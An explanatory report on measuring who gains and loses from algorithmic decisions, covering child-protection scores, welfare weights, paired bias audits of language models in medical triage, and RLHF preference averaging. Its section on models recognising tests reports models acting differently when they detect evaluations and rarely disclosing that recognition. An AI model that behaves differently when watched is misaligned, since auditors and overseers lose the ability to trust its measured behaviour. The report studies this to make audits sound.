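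Giving the Colorado score to workers reduced injuries and probably narrowed gaps in harm, although an auditor who examined only the score would have had good reason to object to it. The model predicted the agency's own past behaviour, and following it strictly would have widened some gaps. But workers overrode the score when they knew something it left out, and their decisions without it had serious faults. Allegheny also had a Black–White gap in investigations of nearly 11 points before the county had a score.

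Human judgement doesn't always help in this way. Doctors could have corrected the US health risk score, but they barely changed who got a place. Grimon and Mills cite research in which judges who overrode risk scores were less lenient towards Black defendants. Allegheny's results suggest that limiting discretion may help in some cases, since the gap narrowed most among the high scores that led to an investigation by default. But screeners there also used their judgement well. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that when a technical fault displayed some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow them.

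The results from the two counties therefore support different conclusions about how firmly to tie decisions to a score. The Colorado teams had helped design the tool and had been trained on what the model left out. Workers who know less about a model, or have less time, may not catch its mistakes. An organisation can test whether its own workers do by randomising access to the tool for a few months, as researchers have also done with chatbots.

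Both studies compare having a score with having none, so neither shows that the choice of target was harmless. A score with a better target might have prevented more injuries. Grimon and Mills tried a rule that chose children by predicted hospital harm. It was no more likely to beat the workers with the existing score, possibly because their model predicted harm poorly. A perfect forecast of harm could have done better if investigations were very effective, so richer data may help.

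Hospital records also leave out the harm an investigation can do to a family. It can be intrusive and traumatic even when it finds nothing, and counts of injuries or removals would not include that harm. If the Colorado figures are right, about 130 fewer Black children were investigated per 1,000 reported.

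## Add up gains and losses by group

A trial or cut-off design can estimate how much a place in a programme helps the people who get one. When a rule moves places between groups, multiplying that benefit by the number of places each group gains or loses gives the group's total gain or loss. This is the same calculation done earlier for Ana and Ben, with groups instead of individuals.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) sets out the basic accounting. An administrator with a budget of B and a cost of c per person can help B/c people. The value of an allocation is the total benefit to the people who get help, and its regret is how far that total falls short of the best the same budget could achieve. A single total does not show who lost, so the evaluator needs one for each group. If bᵢ is the benefit of a place to person i, and pᵢ is that person's chance of getting one, the loss to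 group g is

loss_g = Σ (pᵢ under the alternative rule − pᵢ under the actual rule) × bᵢ,

summed over the members of g. Take a woman whom a place would save 4 days in hospital. If the alternative would raise her chance of a place from 20% to 70%, she adds 2 days to her group's loss. Both rules must have the same budget. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of having more places.

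A rule that ranks people perfectly by need can still show a large loss in this accounting. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) points out that homelessness services often prioritize the most vulnerable household, while evaluators often count how many households stay housed.

### An example with assumed benefits

In the one-way simulation for the US health risk score, 288 more of every 1,000 places went to Black patients. For illustration, we assume that each person who got one of these 288 places avoids 4.4 days in hospital on average, and that each person who missed out would have avoided 5.0.

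- The omitted group loses 288 × 5.0 = 1,440 days.
- Others gain 288 × 4.4 = 1,267 days.
- The net loss is 173 days.

Reporting only the net loss would make the problem look small, although the omitted group lost more than eight times that amount. As in a cut-off design, the averages must describe the people whose places would change, not the whole group.

An evaluator may think a day in hospital matters more for a group that is already worse off. A welfare weight of 1.5 on the omitted group raises the net loss to 1.5 × 1,440 − 1,267 = 893. The table shows how the result changes with the weight and the other assumptions. The 126 places in the second row come from the study's retrained model.

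| Places moved, and average benefit lost and gained | Net effect, weight of 1 | Net effect, weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 288 places, 5.0 lost and 4.4 gained | −173 | −893 |
| 126 places, 5.0 lost and 4.4 gained | −76 | −391 |
| 288 places, 5.0 lost and 5.0 gained | 0 | −720 |
| 288 places, 4.4 lost and 5.0 gained | +173 | −461 |

In the first row, the weight accounts for 720 of the 893. At a weight of 1, the data would have the same effect only if the people who got the places benefited by 1.9 days instead of 4.4. In the last row, the actual rule saves more hospital days than the alternative, but the weight alone turns this gain into a loss.

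No dataset contains the right weight. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, describe two traditional answers: one, named after Jeremy Bentham, counts a unit of benefit equally for everyone, and the other, named after John Rawls, puts all the weight on the worst-off person. Economists have also inferred weights from existing policies and from surveys.

Weights that sound neutral can count people in different groups very differently. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a population in which one of two groups makes up 90%. A planner could weight the groups by size, or weight their average losses equally so that the larger group doesn't dominate the total. Equal weighting counts each member of the small group nine times as much as each member of the large one.

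It therefore makes sense to publish the unweighted gains and losses first, then the weight at which the verdict changes. In the example, that weight is 4.4/5.0 = 0.88, so the actual rule is better only if a day for the omitted group counts for less than 0.88 of a day for anyone else, which few people would defend.

### Fairness as a planner's problem

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) uses the weights to choose the admission rule. A planner with a fixed number of places maximises the total outcome of the people admitted, with each person's outcome multiplied by their group's weight. The best rule ranks people by weight times predicted outcome and admits them from the top until the places run out. If the cut-off is a predicted outcome of 6 for people with a weight of 1, it is 4 for a group with a weight of 1.5.

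The weights change the cut-offs but not the predictions. A planner who cares a great deal about a disadvantaged group still wants the most accurate predictor, even if it uses group membership. Rambachan and colleagues find that this holds even when the training data are biased, provided the data carry some information about the real outcome and the planner corrects for the bias afterwards. They recommend that private firms that build the algorithms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, and that regulators let these firms use any characteristic that helps prediction.

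This clearly separates a question of fact from a question of values, but it assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome counts. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the US health risk score as a case where people disagreed about the outcome itself. A higher weight on Black patients would have given them some of the places that went to others, but the score would still have ranked patients within each group by cost. The planner also needs to know how the recorded outcome relates to the real one, and this information is missing when an objective is incomplete.

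### Constraints that leave every group worse off

Computer scientists more often add a fairness constraint to training, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' error rates. Hu and Chen show that a tighter limit can hurt both groups. For example, a lender might approve 50% of one group and 40% of another, while a stricter version of its model approves 38% and 35%. The gap in approval rates would shrink from 10 points to 3, but the lender would turn away 120 more people per 1,000 in the first group and 50 more per 1,000 in the second.

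Hu and Chen prove that such cases exist for support vector machines, which classify people by drawing a boundary between two classes. As the constraint tightens, the boundary moves and the model fits its data less well. For a while nobody's decision changes, so the model meets a stricter standard without helping anyone. Then the boundary moves past someone and the decision about that person flips, sometimes from yes to no. They found examples where both groups lost in the Adult dataset, a standard test set of US census records.

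One dataset cannot show how common this is. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues later argued in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular constraints often make marginalised people worse off and can make every group worse off.

The result also depends on Hu and Chen's measure of welfare, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. By that measure, a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit. Both groups can lose approvals only if the total number of approvals can fall. If a programme has 1,000 places to fill, the places one group loses go to the other, but both groups could still end up in worse health if the places went to people who benefit less.

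### Who gains and who loses

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to the usual definitions of fairness. Under most of these, an algorithm is fair if it treats people of equal merit alike, where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. An employer that could predict profit perfectly and hired purely for profit would therefore count as fair. Kasy and Abebe would instead measure how the algorithm changes things that matter to the people it affects, such as income or time in jail. They would count everyone in the wider population and look at inequality within groups as well as between them.

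They illustrate this with data on COMPAS, a score used in the US to predict reoffending. They estimated how a higher score affects time in jail, then compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Reoffended among those scored above 4, Black and white | Mean days in jail, Black | Mean days in jail, white | Gap in days |
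|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by a point | 67% and 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual | 64% and 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% and 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

By the definition of fairness they test, high scorers should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. The actual scores come closer to this than the shifted ones, yet the gap in jail time is almost twice as wide. Perfect prediction meets the standard exactly and adds about 13 days in jail for the average defendant of either race. (Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the groups rises at each step, but their own figures show the gap narrowing slightly at the last one.)

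These estimates depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features got higher or lower scores for reasons unrelated to their jail time. The estimates also leave out the people a released defendant might harm, who should be included in a full account of gains and losses.

Kasy and Abebe also work backwards from a rule to the weights that would justify it, and use those weights to measure whose interests have power. In the example of 1,000 places, giving a place to someone who gains 4.4 days over someone who would gain 5.0 is right only if the first person's days count at least 1.14 times as much. This weight may be unintended, since the company that built the health score was predicting costs and may never have considered whose health it was valuing. But with a specific figure, the organisation can defend or correct the weight.

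### Why accuracy by group is a poor substitute

Developers often report a model's accuracy separately for each group and treat a difference as unfairness. This is much easier than measuring benefits, but it doesn't show how much each group gains or loses. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, all ten errors deny care to sick people, and care would have spared each of them 5 days in hospital. In the second, all ten errors give care to healthy people who didn't need it. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but its errors add 50 days in hospital for the first group and none for the second.

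Unequal accuracy can be just as misleading. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform better on some groups than on others. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of either 5% or 95%, and everyone in another has a risk of either 40% or 60%. The best yes-or-no predictions will be right 95% of the time for the first group and 60% of the time for the second. No model using the same information could do better for the second group, so making the two equal would mean doing worse for the first.

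For a fairer comparison, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match the group on some factor, such as age, then checking whether the model still does worse on the group. If the difference disappears, that factor may explain it. However, a poor model can pass this check. The check can also be unreliable when the data leave people out in a way that depends on their outcomes, unless the evaluator knows how that happened.

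They limit their analysis to settings where accurate prediction serves everyone's interests. One justification is that people at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies. A care programme with 1,000 places does not meet the second condition and may not meet the first. Narayanan (2025) makes a broader objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. That goes a little far, since a model that misses most of one group's illnesses is a good reason to look for harm, even though it doesn't show how large the harm is.

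### Estimation error can shift losses between groups

A planner who has settled on the weights still has to train the model on limited data. Fallah and colleagues study how the resulting errors fall on two groups that must share one model. US lending law is commonly read as forbidding a separate model for each group, and employment law discourages it. (Such laws may also rule out the group-specific cut-offs in Rambachan and colleagues' solution.)

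In a simple example, a model has one coefficient, whose ideal value is 0 for the red group and 2 for the blue group. Each group's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. A planner who weights the groups equally wants a coefficient of 1, which gives each group a loss of 1. With limited data, she gets 1.1 instead. The average loss, which is her objective, rises only 1%, to 1.01, because the blue group's loss falls to 0.81 while the red group's rises 21%, to 1.21.

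This happens because the planner's target is at the bottom of the weighted average's curve, where small movements barely change the average. Each group's own curve slopes at that point, so the same movement helps one group and hurts the other. The two groups can never both gain from the error, and Fallah and colleagues prove that for one version of their model, with enough data, each group has close to an even chance of gaining.

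Collecting equal amounts of data from the groups does not solve this. In one simulation, each group had 30 people, but one group's characteristics were 2.5 times as spread out. That group's prediction error rose more on average, because the same mistake in the coefficients changes predictions more for people with more extreme characteristics. The best sample sizes depend on the weight the planner gives each group, how noisy each group's outcomes are and how different the groups are. When the groups differ greatly and their characteristics are poorly known, roughly equal samples tend to work best, even if one group gets more weight.

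Their groups lose prediction accuracy, which is not the same as losing health or money. But if errors in a score determine who gets a place, retraining on a new sample could shift places between groups while overall accuracy barely changes. An evaluator can check for this by retraining the model on many random resamples of the data and recording each group's total benefit after each run.

### Small groups, mixed units and missing people

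Differences in benefit between groups are hard to measure. Suppose days in hospital per person have a standard deviation of 10, and a trial has 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated people in each group. Even if the number of places were certain, the 95% interval for the omitted group's loss of 1,440 days would run from about 1,190 to 1,690. The interval for the net loss of 173 days would run from a gain of 184 to a loss of 530. The trial could therefore show that the omitted group lost a lot without showing whether the rule did harm overall, which is another reason to report the figures separately. Reliably detecting the difference between benefits of 4.4 and 5.0 days would take about 35,000 people, and some groups in the Colorado child-protection trial had only 23.

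If 20 groups have no real differences, independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Evaluators can limit this risk by naming the groups and the outcome before they see the data. They can also set the welfare weight in advance, since an organisation that chooses it afterwards can often get the verdict it wants. Fallah and colleagues derive an error bound that holds for every weight at once, so choosing the weight late need not invalidate the statistics, but the bound doesn't prevent an organisation from choosing a convenient weight.

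Benefits also come in different units. An algorithm might save one group days in hospital and cost another group wages. Kasy and Abebe describe a common unit, the sum of money that a person would find as good as the treatment. But a poor person may accept $100 in place of something a rich person would want $300 for. Adding up the dollars would then count the same benefit three times as much for the rich person, unless the evaluator gives a poor person's dollar three times the weight. If no conversion is convincing, it is better to leave the units separate.

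Overlapping groups cause double counting. If Black patients lose 1,440 days and women lose 900, adding the two figures counts Black women's losses twice. Dividing people into separate cells avoids this, but two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 cells, so 1,000 places average only 25 per cell. Narrow groups may be too small to measure, but broad ones can hide large losses among some of their members. Kasy and Abebe suggest also reporting the effect at each percentile of the outcome, which shows, without naming groups, whether the worst-off people lose.

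Some people bear costs without appearing in the data. *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) notes that most research on targeting assumes that helping one person doesn't affect anyone else. If a city gives rent subsidies to selected families, their extra demand may raise rents for neighbours who never applied. A sample of applicants wouldn't include those neighbours, so the evaluator also has to measure rents.

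An evaluator can't sample future patients, so their losses have to be projected. If an omitted group gets fewer places today, it may also leave fewer records for training the next model, and its loss could grow. If the group lost the same 1,440 days every year for five years, the total would be 7,200 days. If the annual loss grew by 10% a year, the total would be about 8,800. An evaluator can publish both totals with their assumptions, but will need later data to tell which is closer.

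## Apply paired audits to general-purpose models

The methods described so far suit a system that makes one kind of decision about a known set of people. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, might screen applicants for a company, sort emergency patients for a hospital and answer legal questions from the public. Nobody can list all of its decisions, so any audit covers only a few.

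Developers train general-purpose models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. A hospital has a different goal, which is to see the sickest patients first. The training data contain no recorded target for that task, so an auditor can't compare the target with patients' needs, as researchers did with the US health risk score. The hospital's instructions also change the model's answers, and developers replace versions within months, often before anyone could follow what happened to the patients.

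Paired audits still work, because they require only a way to send requests and read the answers.

### Changing the patient in a medical case

One of the largest medical tests is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results.

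The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

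A paired audit shows that the description changed the answer, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which answer was better, and therefore who was harmed. An extra scan can find a hidden injury or lead to pointless treatment, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay the care a patient came for.

Newer tests of race and sex have found much less bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including one released the month before. They used six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and varied the patient's race and sex with either a label or a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

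A looser correction, applied within each model, left six differences, all in favour of Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The evidence on opioids is also less precise than that on pain ratings. Across all comparisons on the clinician's cases, it rules out only gaps above roughly 16 points.

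The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Omar and colleagues used older models, asked different questions and included labels such as homelessness. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. An audit limited to race and sex would miss a model that treats homeless patients badly.

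A poorly designed test case can also hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those models could not have shown a gap in rated pain, however biased they were, so the researchers removed the rating before the main test.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) told models to ignore non-clinical traits, then compared each case with a version that added one phrase about the patient. Any added phrase might change an answer, so this kind of test also needs a version with an irrelevant phrase.

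### Answers that change by themselves

A language model can give different answers to the same request. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with medical decisions. They ran 16 invented cases, unchanged, through their main model ten times each. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average, but the rate varied by decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

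Many audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the patient's description changes. If a model recommends an action with probability p under one description and q under the other, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the disagreement that rerunning the model on the same description would produce, averaged over the two descriptions. Only the last term comes from changing the description. Suppose a model refers a patient 50% of the time under one description and 60% under the other. The expected flip rate is 50%. Noise accounts for 49 points of that and the change in description for only 1, even though one group gets 100 more referrals per 1,000 patients.

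A high flip rate is therefore poor evidence of bias, and a model may still be unfair if its flip rate is no higher than the noise. Young and Matthews cite triage audits in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, but those figures can't be interpreted without reruns. Counting which group came out ahead in each discordant pair, as McNemar's test does, avoids this problem because random flips should fall equally in both directions.

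Omar and colleagues reran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, averages can stay the same while many individual answers change. Lowering a model's randomness setting helps, though not always. At the lowest setting, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave consistent answers, but one reached over the internet still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time.

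### What users reveal about themselves

Chatbots also affect the people who use them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024) argues that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. OpenAI studied bias linked to users' names in real chats. ChatGPT can store a user's first name and use it in later conversations, so the same request might get a different answer depending on who sent it.

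That study describes models from 2024, but later researchers have reused its approach. Tonneau and colleagues compared names with dialect and other cues in requests for medical, salary and legal advice, using three models, including GPT-5.2. To test names, they attached a stored name to the requests. For each cue, they recorded how the answers changed compared with a request that had no cue, then checked how closely the changes matched across cues.

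The type of cue mattered more than the group. With the same type of cue, the movements for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. For the same group with different types of cue, the correlation was only about 0.66. Dialect was the least similar to the other types, with a correlation of about 0.49. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

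Dialect is hard to isolate because it both signals who sent a request and changes the request's wording. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) rewrote prompts in African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with as few changes as possible. Prompts rewritten this way may differ from what people actually type. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their prompts and a native speaker of the dialect check the results.

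The distinction between dialect and identity matters for explaining a gap, but less for measuring who it harms. Suppose a model misreads a worker's grammar and wrongly tells her that unpaid overtime is legal. She loses the same wages as she would if the model had reacted to her race. An audit of chatbots should therefore include the ways people actually write, even if it can't separate dialect from identity.

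### How many pairs an audit needs

Each pair in a yes-or-no audit scores 1 if only the first group's request succeeds, −1 if only the second group's does, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of discordant pairs and g the true gap, the variance of that score is d − g². To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, the gap must be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With n independent pairs, this means

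n = 2.80² × (d − g²) / g².

In the hiring audit, 5.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a gap of 1 percentage point takes about 4,500 pairs. It would take about 1,800 pairs for Gemma 4 31B, with 2.3% discordant, and about 9,200 for GPT-oss-120b, with 11.7%.

A developer who wants to check twenty uses, ten group contrasts and five languages would have 1,000 combinations, or cells, to test and would need 4.5 million pairs. Testing 1,000 cells at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms if no gaps existed. A Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, roughly triples the number of pairs needed.

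The requests themselves are cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 short answers from 12 commercially hosted configurations, or about 39 cents per 1,000. The table applies that price to three audits.

| Audit | Cells | Pairs | Cost of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use in one language | 10 | 45,000 | $35 |
| Twenty uses in five languages | 1,000 | 4.5 million | $3,500 |
| The same, with the strict correction | 1,000 | 13.9 million | $10,900 |

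Larger models and longer answers would cost more. The most expensive configuration in that study cost about $2.18 per 1,000 answers, which would raise the middle figure to about $20,000. A large developer could easily afford that.

Realistic cases are much harder to get. The 4,500 pairs must come from different cases, because swapping the name on one case 4,500 times reveals little about any other case. The ten contrasts can share cases, but twenty uses in five languages would still need 450,000 cases. For comparison, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) uses 75 handwritten templates for charity appeals, checked against 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns.

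With too few cases, even large gaps can go undetected. Young and Matthews used six cases, so the differences have only 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. No result could have stayed statistically significant after a correction for comparing seven groups with White men.

The groups an audit compares also have to make sense locally. An American name that suggests a Black applicant may mean nothing to a user in Beijing, where other distinctions may matter more. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models for bias by patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. The biases varied between models and tasks.

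A company that deploys a model is in a better position to audit it than the developer, because the company can draw cases from its own records and only has to test the few cells it uses.

### Judging open-ended answers

Most of these audits force the model to answer with a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, which makes the answers easy to compare. Young and Matthews also collected a one-sentence explanation with each answer but did not analyse it. Real users mostly get paragraphs, in which a model might give one group vaguer advice, fewer warnings or a colder tone without changing its conclusion.

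Auditors can't read millions of paragraphs, so they use another language model as a grader. This works only if the grader is equally accurate for each group. Suppose 2% of the answers to one group and 3% of the answers to another are harmful. If the grader catches 90% of the first group's harmful answers but only 60% of the second's, it flags 1.8% of the answers to each group and hides the gap. If both true rates were 2%, the same grader would flag 1.8% and 1.2%, falsely showing a gap.

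Graders could easily make this error. If dialect changes how a model answers a question, it may also change how a model judges a conversation written in that dialect. Removing names before grading should reduce bias from names, but removing dialect would require rewriting the conversation.

People can check a sample for each group and correct the results for the grader's errors. If the grader catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

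true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Estimating s takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If s is around 90%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 140 harmful answers. At a harm rate of 2%, people would have to read about 7,000 randomly chosen answers for each group. They can't read only the flagged answers, because that would leave out the harmful ones the grader missed.

Vague questions add to the difficulty. Controlled-drug caution was the one decision for which Bellibatlu and colleagues gave no criteria, and it was the least stable decision for three of their six models. Asking a grader whether an answer is "respectful" could cause similar instability, so it is better to ask whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor.

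### Whether a result carries over

A result for one task may not hold for another. Lukk asked 14 models to judge requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it.

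Their result is strongest for hiring. For triage, they could not rule out a ranking penalty of up to 0.23 places, more than three times the largest Lukk had found. They knew this partly because they had planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test whether the audit would find them. The audit measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Other audits could copy this check, which shows whether an audit that found no bias could have detected it.

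The same model can give different answers under different settings. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain about 0.35 to 0.38 points higher on the clinician's cases but offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. These changes affected all patients and were mostly larger than the differences between groups.

The choice of model mattered even more. On the same cases, one model recommended the higher opioid dose for a White man in 6% of answers and another did so in 93%. This could produce a racial gap even if each model treated everyone alike. Suppose a hospital whose patients are 80% Black and 20% White uses the first model, and an equally large hospital with the opposite mix uses the second. Across the two hospitals, about 23% of Black patients and 76% of White patients would get a recommendation for the higher dose. A paired audit of either model would find nothing.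 (The higher dose isn't necessarily better, and the clinician who wrote the cases preferred the lower one throughout.)

A single name can also skew the results. Gemma 3 12B seemed to give slightly higher pain ratings to patients in every other group than to White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, the other White male name.

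For these reasons, a company should repeat the audit for each new version, prompt or setting. A fixed set of cases makes this quick, but showing that the gap has changed takes more data than finding the gap did. At the discordance rate used above, detecting a 1-point change between two versions takes about 9,100 pairs per version if their results are independent. A company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the model has changed, so it should also repeat the audit on a schedule.

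### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

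A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and neither necessarily changes its answer, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of bias audits are invalid. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and criticises Anthropic for reporting little about how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. An alignment evaluation may also look very different from a routine question about a patient's pain. If the model wonders about tests just as often with real users, its test answers could still be typical.

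Some evidence suggests that models can answer differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values slant their answers, a different kind of bias from the one in this section. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the slant in almost every model tested. The ordinary prompts had apparently not triggered the same caution. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts resembling gender-bias tests made six open models use "they" more and "he" less. They don't claim that the models recognized the test, since the wording alone could have this effect.

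Lukk's results are weaker evidence than they first appear. When models divided $10,000 between appeals, the racial gap was $121 in disguised tests but $36 when the appeals differed only in the name. An equal split is the obvious answer to otherwise identical appeals, whether or not a model detects a test. Vohra and Ravikiran's models also produced ties between applications that differed only in a hobby.

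If a model shows no gap on prompts it recognises as tests, an audit will understate the gap on the others. When the model recognises a share r of the prompts, the gap on the rest is the measured gap divided by 1 − r. A measured gap of 0.5 points would mean a gap of 0.51 points on the other prompts at r = 2%, the rate at which models identified Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings as fairness tests without being asked. At 89%, the rate for their undisguised rankings, it would mean 4.5 points. These are worst cases, because recognition may have no effect.

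A model that recognises a bias test might also exaggerate a gap by favouring Black or female applicants more than it normally would, which might explain some of the hiring results. However, Karvonen and Marks found that preferences for these groups grew when they made their hiring prompts more realistic, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Auditors can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. It is better to run the same comparison in both obvious and disguised forms and see whether the gap changes. Auditors with access to real requests can also swap the names in those, since the people who wrote them weren't testing anything.

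## Trace costs to users and non-users of general-purpose models

A paired audit can show that a chatbot answers two groups differently, but not that anyone earned less, learned less or got worse care as a result. To find that out, an evaluator has to follow people over time, and can use the training objective to help choose whom to follow.

### Whose preferences the training rewards

Developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which scores answers so as to predict the raters' choices, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the usual formula is

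P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. The best fit scores short answers ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher, so a model trained to maximise the score writes short answers for everyone. The fit also doesn't measure how much people care. If short answers are worth 1 more than detailed ones to each person in the majority and 5 less to each person in the minority, then among 100 users the majority gains 70 in total and the minority loses 150.

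Losses can accumulate for the same people because, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out, someone can be in the minority on length, formality and style at once. If 30% of users are in the minority on each trait, independently, and the model follows the majority, 34% of users get what they want on all three traits and about 3% get it on none.

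Recruiting different raters helps only partly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains many kinds of people, from a representative one, which contains them in the same proportions as the population. The majority in a representative pool still outvotes a 30% minority, and an unrepresentative pool can produce results that most users would vote against.

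There is little direct evidence that averaging does this in deployed chatbots. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) documents the loss of minority judgments in one dataset of posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Its claim that the same happens when developers tune language models is only a hypothesis. With three labels per post, a 2–1 split could also mean that one person misread the post. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' demographic traits explain almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they are, so an evaluator can't dismiss one group's disagreement as carelessness.

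### Measuring the loss by group

To measure the loss, an evaluator needs to know who made each choice. The PRISM dataset includes this information and, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. The evaluator can hold back some of each person's choices, check how well the reward model predicts them, and average the results by group.

Researchers also simulate people, because they then know exactly what each one wants. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three groups of 20 raters who want concise, detailed or formal answers. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used mostly synthetic people to study how developers ration expensive human labels. Developers let an AI model guess most people's preferences and pay for real answers to only some questions, so people with fewer real labels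 have to rely more on the guesses.

They score how well the labels represent a person as

U = 1 − average of (p − y)²,

where p is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first answer, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if not. A real label has no error. A prediction of 70% costs 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and guessing 50% every time gives U = 75%.

Without human labels, the average score was about 82% across four collections of synthetic people and about 77% to 78% for the worst-served tenth. The simulated labels did far worse for 3,130 real respondents to US opinion surveys, who chose among three to five options. The labels averaged 42% to 44%, while giving every option an equal chance would have scored at least 60%. Results from synthetic people may therefore understate how badly simulated labels represent real people.

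Ding and colleagues then paid for 20% of the labels, choosing them to maximise

Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

A higher weight w gives a group more priority, and a lower ρ gives more priority to anyone who is currently badly represented. At ρ = 1, equal improvements count equally apart from the weights. At ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 77% counts about 26% more than the same improvement for someone at 82%.

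One test doubled the weight on the tenth of people who seemed worst represented at the start and set ρ to −5. Compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, that group's score rose by 3.3 to 3.8 percentage points, but the average score for whoever ended up in the bottom tenth fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

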